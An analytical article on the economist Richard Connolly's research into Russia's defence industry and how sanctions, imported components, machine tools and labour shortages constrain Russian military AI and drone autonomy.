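# Richard Connolly on the economic and industrial limits to Russian military AI and autonomy

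## Who Richard Connolly is and what he has said about military AI

Richard Connolly is a British specialist on Russia's economy and defence industry. He studies what Russian arms factories can build, where they get their money, parts and workers, and how Western sanctions have changed this. He has seldom addressed how far Russia can go with military artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, but his findings bear on that question.

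Connolly argues that Russia can build large numbers of adequate weapons but will find it hard to build much better ones across the full range. The arms industry has kept replacing the tanks, guns and aircraft lost in Ukraine, largely by repairing Soviet-era stocks, importing electronics through third countries and settling for good-enough designs. None of these methods yields a new generation of technology. In *Red Star Rising?*, a study of Russian arms production up to 2030, Connolly (2026) describes a country that is "reconstituting mass but not transforming the quality" of what it makes.

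If Connolly is right, the same limits should apply to AI and robots, which also need chips, factories and scarce specialists. This is mostly an inference from his work, since he appears to have published nothing devoted to military AI, and the few sentences in which he mentions it do not set out any such limit. An obvious objection is that a cheap drone that follows its target using a commercial chip and freely available software may be exactly the kind of adequate weapon that, by his account, Russia builds well.

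### Basic terms

OPK is the Russian abbreviation for the country's defence industry, which is made up of mostly state-owned arms makers, design bureaus and research institutes. Their main customer is the Russian government, which buys through the state defence order (GOZ), its yearly contracts for weapons, repairs and military research. These contracts follow the State Armament Programme, a secret plan covering about ten years. Dual-use goods are products with both civilian and military uses, such as microchips, sensors and machine tools.

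Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or following a target, without a person controlling each step. It comes in degrees, and a drone that a pilot steers by video link has very little of it, even though nobody is on board. A simple autopilot can hold a course without AI, but AI becomes important when the machine has to interpret what its sensors pick up, for instance to tell a truck from a tank.

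### Career and main works

Connolly directs Eastern Advisory Group, a consultancy, and is a senior associate fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He also holds a fellowship at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. He previously directed the Centre for Russian, European and Eurasian Studies at the University of Birmingham and was an associate fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. His RUSI profile lists his field as Russia's political economy, with a focus on sanctions, the criminal seizure of companies, and the defence, financial and energy sectors. It does not mention software or robotics. His clients have included NATO and several Western defence establishments, and the US military's European Command paid for *Red Star Rising?*.

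His main texts on the economy and the arms industry are these:

- *Russia's New State Armament Programme* (2018), which he wrote with Mathieu Boulègue for Chatham House, deals with the procurement plan to 2027 and what it would mean for the armed forces.
- *Russia's Response to Sanctions* (2018) examines the policies with which the Russian government answered the Western sanctions of 2014 and after.
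- *The Russian Economy* (2020), a short introduction for general readers, follows the economy from imperial times and considers why Russia failed to build a Western-type market system. One bookseller dates the second edition of *The Russian Economy* (2026) to 25 November 2026, some months after the summer release that Connolly had expected.
- A chapter on President Vladimir Putin's "super weapons", a group of new missiles and nuclear arms, appeared in 2021 in a Chatham House volume.
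- *Assessing Russian State Capacity to Develop and Deploy Advanced Military Technology* (2022) is a joint work, which CNAS published under the names of Michael Kofman, Connolly, Jeffrey Edmonds, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Samuel Bendett.
- *The Sea in Russian Strategy* (2023), a book that he edited with Andrew Monaghan, includes his own chapter on shipbuilding.
- A chapter on the weak points of the defence industry opens a CNAS report of December 2023 by Connolly, Wezeman and Wilde, among others.
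- *Red Star Rising?* (March 2026) goes through the arms industry branch by branch and projects its output to 2030.

RUSI also lists a new book, *The Kalashnikov Economy*, for publication in 2026. Charter'97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, summarised a 5 December article in *The Telegraph* in which Connolly applies the phrase to an economy that increasingly depends on arms production and state contracts. The defence industry in such an economy draws in labour and investment, and civilian industries lose the chance to develop. The summary does not connect this to AI, but much of the world's AI comes from civilian industry.

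### His statements on AI, autonomy and drones

Connolly's most direct remark on AI is half a sentence in the "super weapons" chapter he contributed to *Advanced military technology in Russia* by Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021). He argued that the Russian defence industry is good at producing new designs, and his examples included "new autonomous platforms and systems utilizing AI" alongside more traditional weapons. His explanation was that the Russian state directs most of its financial support for innovation to military science, so the arms industry innovates faster than the civilian economy.

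The remark is favourable to Russia, which matters when citing Connolly on the limits of Russian AI. It is also thin on detail, since he named no system and did not say how many the industry had built or how well they worked. A design bureau can show a robot at an arms fair years before it enters series production, and some robots never get that far. The remark therefore supports a claim about the range of Russian designs in 2021 but provides little evidence about the AI that troops had.

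It is unclear what Connolly meant by "autonomous". A few pages earlier, he used the word to describe the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and explained that it meant "crewless". If he meant the same thing in the later passage, his "autonomous platforms" would not necessarily be able to make decisions on their own.

The Poseidon also prompted Connolly's only other mention of AI. He cited the analysts Dara Massicot and Edward Geist, who suggested that the torpedo might serve as a test bed for nuclear-powered undersea vehicles that stay out for months. They predicted that, with enough progress in AI or underwater communications, such vehicles could "inaugurate an ominous new era of autonomous undersea warfare". Connolly quoted the prediction without saying how likely he thought that progress was. Either advance could help because radio travels poorly through seawater,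 so a vehicle on a long voyage needs either a better way to receive orders or the ability to operate without them.

Near the end of the chapter, Connolly judged that Russia's links between the sensors that find a target and the missiles that strike it were underdeveloped, so a faster missile might be no more likely to hit a moving ship. AI could help with targeting, for example by sorting sensor data, but he did not discuss it there.

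Other contributors wrote the volume's chapters on military robotics and military AI, and each author is responsible only for his or her own chapter. At a workshop on the same themes, Connolly spoke on the "doomsday" weapons, Samuel Bendett on autonomous systems and Margarita Konaev on AI. The programme is on APAN, a US military information-sharing site. The work was similarly divided in the CNAS report of December 2023, where Gavin Wilde wrote the chapter on Russia's technology and cyber industries.

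The summary of the 2021 volume is a partial exception. All six contributors wrote and agreed it together, so Connolly shares responsibility for what it says about AI and robots. According to the summary, Russia had successfully brought uncrewed vehicles into its operations but was far from getting aerial and ground vehicles to work as a team, and the United States and NATO already led in autonomous systems. The six also thought Russia could gain an edge in collecting the data from which more robust systems learn if it managed to test its AI in combat or similar conditions. That was five months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has provided ample conditions of this kind. The summary is weaker evidence of Connolly's own opinion than his chapter because six people agreed on the text, but it is more specific about AI than anything he has written alone.

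He has said more about drones, nearly all of it about numbers and cost. *Red Star Rising?* does not discuss AI or autonomy, even in the pages on ships and aircraft. The important drones in the naval pages are Ukrainian uncrewed boats, which, together with missiles, drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Sevastopol. In the pages on aircraft, Connolly expects Russia to rely more on drones for reconnaissance and for strikes that would put pilots at risk.

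He gives most attention to the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that flies into its target and that Russia now builds under the name Geran. He values it because it is cheap and plentiful enough to exhaust air defences. In a long war of attrition, a 1,001st drone with an 80 per cent success rate can add more than a 100th drone with a 99 per cent rate.

In the same pages, Connolly probably comes closest to describing a limit on military AI. He expects Russia to find it easier to mass-produce attack drones than to make rapid leaps in seekers, which missiles use to find their targets, or in sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Engineers now use AI for both tasks. But Connolly was writing about expensive missiles and did not mention software, and he left open whether a modest AI function on a cheap drone would face the same limit.

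### Russia's official goals

The Russian leadership has high ambitions for AI. In September 2017 Putin told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The government adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. In August 2022 the defence ministry announced a department for AI in weapons development, to bring together research that its own offices, the institutes and the arms companies had been running separately. CNA, an American research organisation that follows Russian military technology, reported the new department that September. Its analysts had by then found no sign in open sources that Russian forces were using AI in Ukraine, though they cautioned that AI leaves few visible traces.

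That finding is now out of date. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Her report, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, also describes how AI and unmanned systems became official priorities at every level of Russian planning. A presidential decree of May 2024 on national goals singles out unmanned systems, autonomous vehicles and AI. In April 2025 Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that oversees the arms industry, that AI would decide the future of Russian weapons development, and he asked for domestically made AI in automated command systems. Two months later he ordered that the new State Armament Programme make large-scale use of AI and include robots for land and sea. The programme is secret, so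 outsiders cannot check how much money backs the order.

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB (the domestic security service), senior economic officials and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. A draft law on AI that exempts defence and security followed in March.

Several of the published targets are nominally civilian or dual-use, but Bondar considers it highly likely that progress towards them will add to military capability. By 2030 Russia plans to raise its domestic computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) and the annual number of AI graduates from about 3,000 to 15,500. A draft strategy for unmanned aviation forecasts about 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. Russian companies are to meet at least three quarters of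 domestic demand by the end of this decade, replacing foreign airframes, engines, electronics and navigation equipment with Russian ones. The draft also estimates that nearly a million drone specialists will be needed, most of them operators and technicians.

The goals are more modest in that Russia is not trying to compete in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which need very large amounts of computing power to train. The national strategy acknowledges the country's limited access to advanced computing. Russian developers instead adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, such as Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. This resembles Connolly's account of the arms factories, where engineers adapt what they can get from abroad.

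CNAS (2024), in a study of the defence ministry's work on AI, noted that the war in Ukraine had often exposed a wide gap between what Russia claims for its forces and what they can do. Connolly made a similar point in March 2026 about the navy, for which Putin had approved a development strategy running to 2050. He wrote that naval power comes from shipyards, training, maintenance and supply chains, not from strategy papers. He was writing about warships, but the same questions about factories, parts and people apply to a plan for 130,000 drones a year with Russian electronics.

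## How the economy and the state-run defence industry shape military research

Much of the money for Russian military research comes from oil and gas revenue. Energy companies pay taxes into the federal budget, which funds the state defence order. That order pays the arms makers of the OPK, and part of it funds research at design bureaus and institutes. Companies can add their own money, but few have much to spare. Connolly has written mainly about the budget and the factories. Two of his past co-authors, Katarzyna Zysk of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies and Mathieu Boulègue of Chatham House, have looked more closely at the research system.

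The state-run defence industry suits missiles, for which the state is the only domestic customer, better than it suits AI. As Zysk noted in her chapter of the 2021 volume by Bendett and colleagues, commercial companies have overtaken the arms industry as the main source of new technology, and Russia is unusual among major powers in relying on a state-driven, top-down model.

### From oil revenue to research contracts

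The budget depends less on energy than it used to. In RUSI's *Russia’s Wartime Economy isn’t as Weak as it Looks* (2025), Connolly cited a forecast that oil and gas would provide 28 per cent of federal tax receipts in 2024, down from 53 per cent in 2018. Revenue from taxes on domestic activity had soared during the war, partly because inflation raised VAT receipts. He still treats oil as essential, telling CNN that Russia had enough money to "just muddle along" as long as it kept pumping oil and selling it at a reasonable price (quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s economy is struggling*, 2025). The summary of Kendall-Taylor, Connolly and colleagues (2023), *Identifying Russian Vulnerabilities and How to Leverage Them*, is harsher, calling the economy "staggeringly dependent" on oil and gas sales, but that judgement reflects Edward Fishman's essay in the collection, not Connolly's.

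A fall in energy prices would not necessarily reduce funding for the armed forces. Chatham House, in an article on the "myth" that Russia cannot sustain its military spending, points out that the share of national output going to defence is a political choice. Even during the economic collapse of the 1990s, it never dropped below 2.7 per cent. In RUSI's *Why Economic Pain Won't Stop Russia's War* (2026), Connolly similarly writes that the state has ring-fenced the military sector during the present war, while civilian investment has weakened and the long-term prospects for technological upgrading have worsened. A fall in oil prices would therefore probably hurt AI first in the civilian companies and universities whose work the arms industry might otherwise use.

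Connolly describes a wartime industry that has turned towards munitions, repair and refurbishment. New technology has to compete with this work for money and engineers, so protecting the military budget does not protect the research within it.

The arms makers' finances are another weak point. Boulègue (2025) writes in *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry* that the government does not pay in advance for state defence orders, so companies borrow to start production. Many then struggle with the debt because the defence ministry presses them to keep prices low. In *Red Star Rising?*, by contrast, Connolly lists advance payments among the tools the state uses to keep arms makers solvent, and he expects their use to continue. Practice may vary between contracts, but the two statements are hard to reconcile as general descriptions.

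They agree that defence companies' profits are thin. Kofman and Connolly (2019), in *Why Russian Military Expenditure Is Much Higher Than Commonly Understood*, saw this as an advantage for the state, which gets more weapons for its money. But a company with little profit can pay for little research of its own and has to work on what the state will fund.

Sanctions have made that problem worse. In his essay for the 2023 collection, Connolly explained that they cut Russian arms makers off from foreign capital, which should make it harder for them to invest in equipment and research. The government can cover the gap from public funds or let companies skimp on the investment that advanced weapons need. He expected output to stay high and quality to suffer, and thought Russia would find it even harder than before the war to produce next-generation weaponry, including "artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled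 control systems".

Here Connolly directly states a limit on Russian military AI, which he does not do in his 2021 chapter. The case for such a limit therefore rests only partly on inference from his work on tanks and missiles. But his statement is brief. He mentions AI once, in a list with fighter aircraft and battlefield sensors, and does not say how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of research money and how much from a lack of foreign parts.

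### Who decides what to research

Rostec, the largest state defence conglomerate, controls about 75 per cent of Russia's arms companies, according to a figure Boulègue cites. From the 2000s onwards, the government merged companies into such conglomerates to cut costs and duplication. Boulègue judges that the mergers left old bottlenecks in place and that Rostec's near-monopoly in some fields has arguably stifled competition and research. The drone industry is an example. Samuel Bendett told *Newsweek*, in an interview excerpted by CNAS (2023), that large state-backed companies were drowning out smaller makers, which had new ideas but could not mass-produce.

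Although the state owns the defence industry, the armed forces do not firmly control what its engineers work on. Pavel Podvig, who wrote the chapter on space in the 2021 volume, found that military research and procurement depend more on what the industry can offer than on what the armed forces request. He thought this pattern was inherited from the Soviet Union and was typical of Russian military research in general.

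Robotics has suffered from the same habit. Zysk quotes Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, then head of the defence ministry's directorate for innovative research, who complained in 2014 that Russian companies had developed many robotic systems without considering what the services needed, and that the products were largely useless. The directorate later set up channels to collect requirements from military commands, and its staff began attending exercises and trials. Connolly remarks in the same volume that the industry keeps producing new autonomous systems. That may be a sign of inventiveness, but Presnukhin's complaint is a reason for caution, since companies may also produce many designs without consulting the users.

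The government has tried to connect military research with the civilian world. In 2012 it created the Advanced Research Foundation, which develops civilian and dual-use technology and gives high priority to AI. Its projects include Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle. The Era technology campus followed in 2018 at Anapa, on the Black Sea. Era works directly for the armed forces. Its 14 priority fields include AI, robotics and pattern recognition. Conscripts with scientific training do research there in special units, alongside people from arms makers, universities and some civilian technology companies. In 2019 the defence ministry reported results that included neural networks and autonomous control of drones, though Zysk does not indicate how many reached the troops.

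Zysk withheld judgement on whether such a large, centrally run network would produce much innovation. She noted that Skolkovo, the innovation centre near Moscow that the government had promoted as a Russian Silicon Valley, had been a disappointment. Boulègue was blunter, writing in the web edition of his Chatham House paper that the OPK rarely interacts with the civilian world because it classifies too much and the two sides distrust each other. He considered the state-centred model uncompetitive against Western start-ups backed by venture capital.

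Secrecy probably harms AI development more than it harms rocketry. A missile bureau can keep most of its work in-house, but developers of target-recognition systems need large collections of military images and repeated feedback from users. A civilian company cannot help much if it is not allowed to see either.

Arms makers have also not moved far into civilian markets, where they might have learned commercial methods. In 2016 the government set a target for civilian and dual-use goods to make up 30 per cent of OPK output by 2025 and half by 2030. Boulègue calls the effort a failure so far, because the companies lacked suitable production lines and the war then took priority.

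Connolly thinks more highly of Russian private business, at least outside research. In the 2025 RUSI commentary, he credited the country's large and growing class of private companies with much of its unexpected ability to adapt to sanctions. But he was describing companies that find new suppliers and meet demand from consumers and the state. He added that, over some 500 years, Russia's economic system has rarely sustained innovation across the whole economy, because rulers have usually put the state's needs above the market's.

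### What the "super weapons" show

Connolly's 2021 chapter is the main evidence against a simple account of decline. It covers six weapons, five of which Putin unveiled in March 2018. Sarmat is a heavy intercontinental missile, and Avangard is a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards its target. The Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile are nuclear-powered. Kinzhal and Tsirkon are shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads.

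Connolly drew three lessons about the defence industry from these weapons. One is that old Soviet designs remain useful. Avangard grew out of a Soviet research project that engineers revived after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and it is launched on a Soviet-era rocket.

He also admired the way Russian designers combine old and new technology. Kinzhal is a version of the ground-launched Iskander missile, fired from a modified MiG-31 fighter that gives it extra speed and height. In his view, a rocket booster most likely throws Tsirkon high into the air, and the missile then glides and skips towards the target. That would mean it is not the pure hypersonic cruise missile its reputation suggests, which would run an air-breathing engine for the whole flight. Tsirkon may be no easier to stop, and its design is cheaper and less risky than inventing everything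 from scratch.

His remaining lesson was that new designs keep appearing, including the AI systems he mentioned in passing. He saw no financial reason for the state to stop favouring military over civilian innovation. Sergei Ivanov, defence minister from 2001 to 2007, had suggested that the "super weapons" took about a fifth of the research money in the state defence order while he was in office. That budget grew significantly afterwards, so Connolly thought it unlikely that these projects were crowding out others.

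Three points weaken this inference. According to Connolly, work on Sarmat began in 2009, two years after Ivanov left the ministry, so Ivanov's figure cannot include it. Flight tests also tend to cost more than early design work. Most importantly, the chapter appeared before the full-scale war, which has placed far larger demands on the same budget.

Still, the chapter suggests that low research spending alone does not explain why Russian military AI lags. Military science has had priority for state funding and has produced weapons that few other countries have attempted. Zysk reports that Leonid Gokhberg, a Moscow specialist on innovation, similarly attributes stagnation in the economy as a whole more to inefficient use of funds than to a lack of them.

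Not all of Connolly's lessons apply to AI. Soviet design bureaus left behind rockets, reactors and glide vehicles, but little that a developer of modern neural networks could revive. Combining existing technologies is more promising, since an engineer who puts a foreign open-weight model on a cheap drone takes a similar shortcut to the designers of Kinzhal.

The chapter also points to a weakness more closely related to AI than the missiles are. Russia had built the missiles sooner than the system for directing them, and Connolly called the poor links between sensors and weapons the most important gap in the new capabilities, at least against moving targets. A missile aimed at a fixed building does not need constant updates, but tracking a ship means gathering data from many sensors and acting on it quickly.

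Russia has produced new weapon designs steadily but has been less consistent in turning them into finished weapons, even in a field that Moscow treats as a top priority. In 2021 Connolly reported that a Russian commander expected the Sarmat missile to enter service the following year. By March 2026 Connolly was describing repeated test failures and a missile not yet in service on any meaningful scale. Avangard was in service, but in very small numbers.

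Boulègue goes further and describes "innovation stagnation". He expects the armament programme for 2025–34 to bring simpler products, slower production and lower quality, with the industry keeping to systems it has already tested in battle. This is in tension with Connolly's description of an industry full of new ideas, although four years and a major war separate the two papers. Boulègue does not regard the damage as permanent, and he names drones as one of the few areas in which Russia has replaced imports, which is an important exception for AI.

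### The warning against writing Russia off

Connolly returned to the subject in the 2022 CNAS report he wrote with Kofman, Bendett and two others. It opens with the familiar picture of Russia as a declining power with a stagnant, resource-dependent economy, a shrinking population and a serious brain drain. The five do not deny these problems, but they object to the conclusion many analysts and policymakers had drawn from them. They point out that Russia developed new hypersonic missiles, air defences and nuclear weapons with novel propulsion during years of stagnation. They expected the war to weaken Russia and further constrain its military modernisation, but thought it "too soon to count Russia out".

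The report's scenarios for nuclear forces up to 2030 depend on how far sanctions reduce the government's revenue and access to technology, and on how badly the war damages the army, since that damage would force choices about what to fund. Both factors also matter for military AI, but AI does not necessarily have the same priority as nuclear weapons. The leadership believes nuclear weapons guarantee the state's survival, and their funding has been protected for decades. Presidential orders support military AI, but it has a much shorter record of surviving budget cuts.

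### How much the money buys

Comparisons in dollars make Russian military spending look smaller than it is. When Kofman and Connolly wrote about this in 2019, the usual figure was about $60 billion a year, close to British or French spending. Yet Russia had over a million people in its forces and bought more equipment than most European powers combined.

Russian military spending buys more than its dollar value suggests because Russian soldiers, welders and engineers earn far less than American ones. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by comparing what money buys at local prices. In 2019 a dollar cost about 65 roubles on the market, but the International Monetary Fund estimated that 23.4 roubles bought as much in Russia as a dollar did in the United States. Using PPP, Kofman and Connolly put Russian military spending at $150–180 billion a year over the previous five years, and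 perhaps $200 billion with hidden items. By this measure, the United States was spending about four times as much as Russia, rather than ten times as much.

They also reported that Russia spent nearly half of its defence budget on weapons and research, while the United States, Britain and India spent 20 to 25 per cent of theirs on procurement. They did not give a separate figure for research.

The usual PPP rates compare average prices across an economy rather than military costs, and VoxEU's *Why military purchasing power parity matters* warns that they can overstate military spending. This is partly because foreign sellers charge world prices regardless of Russian wages. Kofman and Connolly allowed for imported military equipment and still ranked Russia fourth in the world, behind the United States, China and India. They mention no separate correction for foreign parts in Russian-made weapons.

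An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose Russia spends 100 units on some weapon. A share *d* of the money goes on domestic goods and labour, where each unit buys *k* times as much as it would abroad. The rest goes on imports at world prices. The real value of the spending is then:

100 × (*dk* + 1 − *d*)

Let *k* be 2.5. If 80 per cent of the money stays in Russia, as it might for artillery shells, the 100 units are worth 220. If only 20 per cent stays, as it might for a computing centre full of foreign processors, they are worth 130. Any premium Russia pays to get around sanctions would lower that figure further.

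PPP is therefore more useful for estimating Russia's supply of shells than its supply of AI hardware. AI work as a whole falls somewhere in between, since programmers' wages and electricity are local costs. A team adapting an existing model for a drone may get good value for its roubles, but it will not if it needs thousands of advanced chips.

The size of the domestic share is open to dispute, and Connolly's own emphasis has changed. In 2019 he and Kofman wrote that sanctions had made the arms industry much more self-sufficient, which they thought made PPP an even better measure. By December 2023 he described the industry as highly dependent on foreign components and technology. If the later description is right, the 2019 estimate is probably too high for weapons with a lot of electronics.

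### More state direction, less visible spending

Connolly expects the state to tighten its control over the arms industry by 2030. In *Red Star Rising?*, he forecasts a system closer to an insurance scheme than to Soviet central planning, in which the government absorbs the financial risk so that companies can concentrate on production volume. Subsidies and cheap credit would draw private capital into bottlenecks such as microelectronics and optics. He also expects Russia to relax testing and certification for equipment that will not survive long in battle, and to seek production know-how from friendly countries.

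These conditions could help or hinder military AI. A company with guaranteed profit margins on a proven drone has little reason to take a risk on untested software, but looser certification would let a modest AI function reach the front sooner, even if it often failed.

Much of the money may not appear in the defence budget. Connolly predicts "fiscal prioritisation by stealth", in which state banks lend to arms makers, the sovereign wealth fund injects capital and state-owned companies pay costs that the budget would otherwise cover. This would hide part of the cost of the war and make the shift towards arms production harder to reverse.

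Estimates of Russian military spending depend on what they count. Some include only the "national defence" chapter of the federal budget, while NATO's broader measure adds items such as military pensions and paramilitary forces. Connolly expected military spending to have passed 7 per cent of GDP in 2024 and to grow by nearly a quarter in 2025. Boulègue gives a projection of 6.3 per cent for 2025, but this lower figure is unlikely to mean a cut. On the NATO measure, Connolly expected military spending in 2025 to take around 40 per cent of the federal budget but only about 20 per cent of all government spending, including by the regions. He compared that burden to America's during the Vietnam War. He thought Russia could sustain it because state debt was only about 15 per cent of GDP and annual deficits had been below 3 per cent since 2022.

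None of these totals shows how much Russia spends on research, let alone on AI. If Connolly is right about off-budget finance, they will become even less informative, and a fall in the official defence budget would not prove that Russia was spending less on research or AI.

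## Imported chips, machine tools and scarce skilled workers

Russian arms makers struggle to find enough chips, machine tools and skilled workers, however much Moscow spends on weapons. In *Red Star Rising?*, Connolly treats these shortages as a main reason why Russia can rebuild its armed forces by 2030 but probably cannot transform them. Rebuilding, which he calls reconstitution, means replacing the weapons that the war destroys. Transformation would mean fielding a large force that is more integrated, better networked and more technologically coherent than the one that invaded Ukraine in 2022.

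Connolly estimates what each branch of the forces had in early 2022 and at the end of 2025, and what it will have in 2030 if current rates of production and repair continue. He estimates that Russian plants build or thoroughly modernise 300 to 500 tanks a year. The total stock of armoured vehicles would then stay at around 20,000 until the end of the decade, though it would be smaller if the war continued for longer. Russia does not publish its inventories, and analysts who count wrecks in photographs miss some and may count others twice. Connolly therefore describes his ranges as mid-range readings of open sources, "indicative rather than definitive".

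Connolly's forecast depends on whether output exceeds losses, how long the Soviet-era stocks last and whether foreign parts keep arriving. For military AI, the foreign parts matter most because the Soviet-era stocks contain no usable processors.

The Russia Strategic Initiative, the part of US European Command that funded *Red Star Rising?*, also sponsored Connolly's earlier study of the defence industry under sanctions and export controls. He presented the study, which dealt with military spending, sanctions and the need to rebuild the forces, online, apparently in May 2023. In his December 2023 essay for Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, he expected sanctions to reduce quality, and wrote that munitions might be less accurate and sensors more prone to error. Poor sensors would also hold back AI, because target-recognition software depends on the data they provide.

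### From a foreign factory to a Russian drone

The Geran, the Russian-built version of the Shahed drone, is one Russian weapon that contains foreign parts. *From Shahed to Geran*, a CSIS brief by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, reports that by early 2025 some Gerans carried a Raspberry Pi, a cheap British-designed computer popular with hobbyists, and two mobile-phone modems from the Chinese company ZTE. The first version of this unit probably reported the drone's position over Ukrainian phone networks. If the signal stopped early, Russian operators could guess where the air defences were and send later drones around them.

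An electronic part of this kind can reach a Russian factory in a few steps, as Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions*, and Connolly describe the trade:

1. A front company buys the part from a legitimate maker or distributor, sometimes with a false end-user certificate, the document that names the final user.
2. It ships the part to a country that has not joined the sanctions, where a middleman may relabel or recertify it.
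3. A Russian commercial company that is not on a sanctions list imports the part and sells it to an arms maker.
4. The arms maker fits it to a weapon.

Western governments have mainly sanctioned large defence companies and prominent individuals, which leaves many ordinary importers free to trade. But each middleman charges for its services, and Facon notes that the Russian military has admitted to a 30 per cent rise in the price of microelectronic components.

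Connolly cites an Estonian estimate that about 80 per cent of the foreign parts reaching Russia arrive through China. That includes Western parts that Chinese companies resell as well as parts made in China. Kuzio, in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*, writes that thousands of companies, particularly in China and Hong Kong, help Russia evade sanctions.

Russia has still not fully replaced the imports it lost to sanctions. Facon cites French economists who found that, for two thirds of "strategic" products, imports from countries outside the sanctions had fully made up for the loss, but for the other third they had not.

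### Electronics and sensors

Connolly writes that Russia cannot reliably make microcontrollers, navigation modules or optical components at scale. China instead provides what he calls "technological sufficiency", meaning "enough chips that work well enough, often enough". Many are civilian chips designed for household appliances, cars or telephone networks.

The Geran's satellite antennas show both the strengths of this approach and its dependence on China. Ukraine jams satellite signals to send drones off course. An antenna with several elements can cancel interference from different directions. According to CSIS, a four-element unit can resist three sources of jamming and an eight-element unit seven. Geran antennas had four elements in 2023 and as many as 16 by March 2025. One of the two main factories, at Izhevsk, relied heavily on Russian antennas, while the other, at Alabuga in Tatarstan,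 bought Chinese ones after its Iranian supply ran out. The first circular eight-element unit on a Geran was Chinese. An apparent Russian technical report had recommended that layout after finding a flaw in a domestic model.

Complex weapons are harder to build from whatever is available. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production*, a RUSI study by Watling, Staykov and colleagues, found that Russia's air-defence industry depends on foreign ceramics and advanced microprocessors for its radars and missiles, and uses foreign software to design and test them. *Vulnerabilities in Sukhoi production*, a related RUSI paper by Staykov and Watling (2025), describes a growing capability gap between Russian combat aircraft and their NATO and Chinese counterparts.

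Facon reports some progress with domestic parts. Ukrainian authorities have found more Russian and Belarusian electronics in missile wreckage. These parts are of lower quality than Western equivalents but good enough for the missiles to work. She cannot tell whether this is because sanctions are cutting off Western parts or because Russia is getting better at replacing them. She also finds that counterfeit and substandard imports are a frequent problem, and that shortages of particular components have affected aircraft, shipbuilding, the space programme and precision targeting instruments.

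### Machine tools

Arms makers also need machines that can cut metal accurately thousands of times. Connolly points out that replacing worn artillery barrels uses the same machine tools and skilled labour as building new guns. China supplies mid-range computer-controlled (CNC) machines. These do not always match Western standards, but they keep production lines for missiles, barrels and vehicles running.

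Some of the machines Russia imports through China come from US allies. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that such imports of machines made by the Japanese company Tsugami grew about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. Russia has also increased its own production of industrial equipment, but Facon cautions that higher output is not evidence of quality, and defence managers have complained about domestic machines.

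New machines cannot quickly make up for old factories. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare specialist, said in RUSI's *How China is powering Putin's deadliest new weapon* (2026) that many Russian plants are very old-fashioned and do not make aircraft and engines very quickly or very well. He considered Chinese manufacturing far ahead of Russia's.

The shortage of machine tools probably limits AI-equipped drones less than it limits tanks or guns, as long as China keeps selling the engines. The Geran is a simple drone with a light composite shell, and Russia can buy its engine complete. The Izhevsk factory replaced the Iranian copy of a German engine with two different Chinese copies, so that it would not depend on one supplier. The newer jet-powered models also use Chinese engines.

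### Skilled workers

Connolly attributes the labour shortage to mobilisation, emigration and a shrinking population. The shortage also stems from the years after the Cold War, when, according to European Security & Defence's *Mapping the expansion of Russia's defence industry* (2025), the state left factories to decay and their staff lost their jobs. Many of those people would have trained the workers the industry needs now.

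According to Facon, defence companies have drawn thousands of workers from other industries by offering up to double the national median wage. Connolly expects the government to exempt more skilled workers from conscription, subsidise wages in defence regions and tie technical colleges more closely to factories. It may also restrict workers' freedom to move. Mathers (2025), in *Russia's war machine struggling for workers*, reports that Russia is already turning to African women and conscripted North Koreans to fill defence jobs.

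Such recruits can help to assemble drones, but they are unlikely to replace the engineers who design radars or write target-recognition software. Staykov and Watling found that the makers of Sukhoi aircraft have trouble keeping skilled engineers, who can look for work worldwide. Programmers may be even harder to keep, since they can often move abroad without needing an aircraft manufacturer to hire them. The government's plan to train five times as many AI graduates by 2030 will ease the shortage only if enough of them stay in Russia and choose defence work.

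Russia also has technical talent outside the established arms makers. Since 2022, volunteers, soldiers, engineers and small workshops have been making drones and electronics for the front, funded mostly by private donations. Russians call this network the "popular OPK". Facon writes that the economist Andrei Belousov was appointed defence minister in May 2024 partly to connect this network with the state industry. But she thinks major gains in innovation are unlikely because the OPK changes slowly.

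### How the industry copes

Connolly expects Russia's improvised methods to become permanent policy. State-backed trading houses would combine orders from many arms makers and route them through friendly countries, with diplomatic and financial support. Designers would increasingly build weapons around the parts traders can deliver, which would lower peak performance but make supply more secure. He also expects looser testing, which would speed up these redesigns.

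In November 2023 Ukrainians found a modem in a 3D-printed box taped to the tail fin of a Geran drone. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version, and by the end of the year it had moved inside the body. Engineers also tried a Starlink satellite terminal, but it did not enter regular use. According to CSIS, engineers answer operators' requests in a matter of weeks. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a drone whose satellite receiver had been installed only a week earlier.

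Connolly also expects the government to require reserves of chips, optics and other supplies. These would help keep production going if a trade route closed, but they tie up money. Stockpiling suits explosives and bearings, which remain useful for years, better than it suits parts such as four-element antennas. A store of those antennas would have lost much of its value between 2023 and 2025.

Iran gave Russia a simple, modular drone and a way to produce it in quantity under sanctions. North Korea supplied shells, which freed Russian factories for other work. China provides electronics, machinery, chemicals and payment channels, but it has not transferred advanced weapons systems. Connolly concludes that this foreign help lets Russia endure but does not let it overcome its technological limits.

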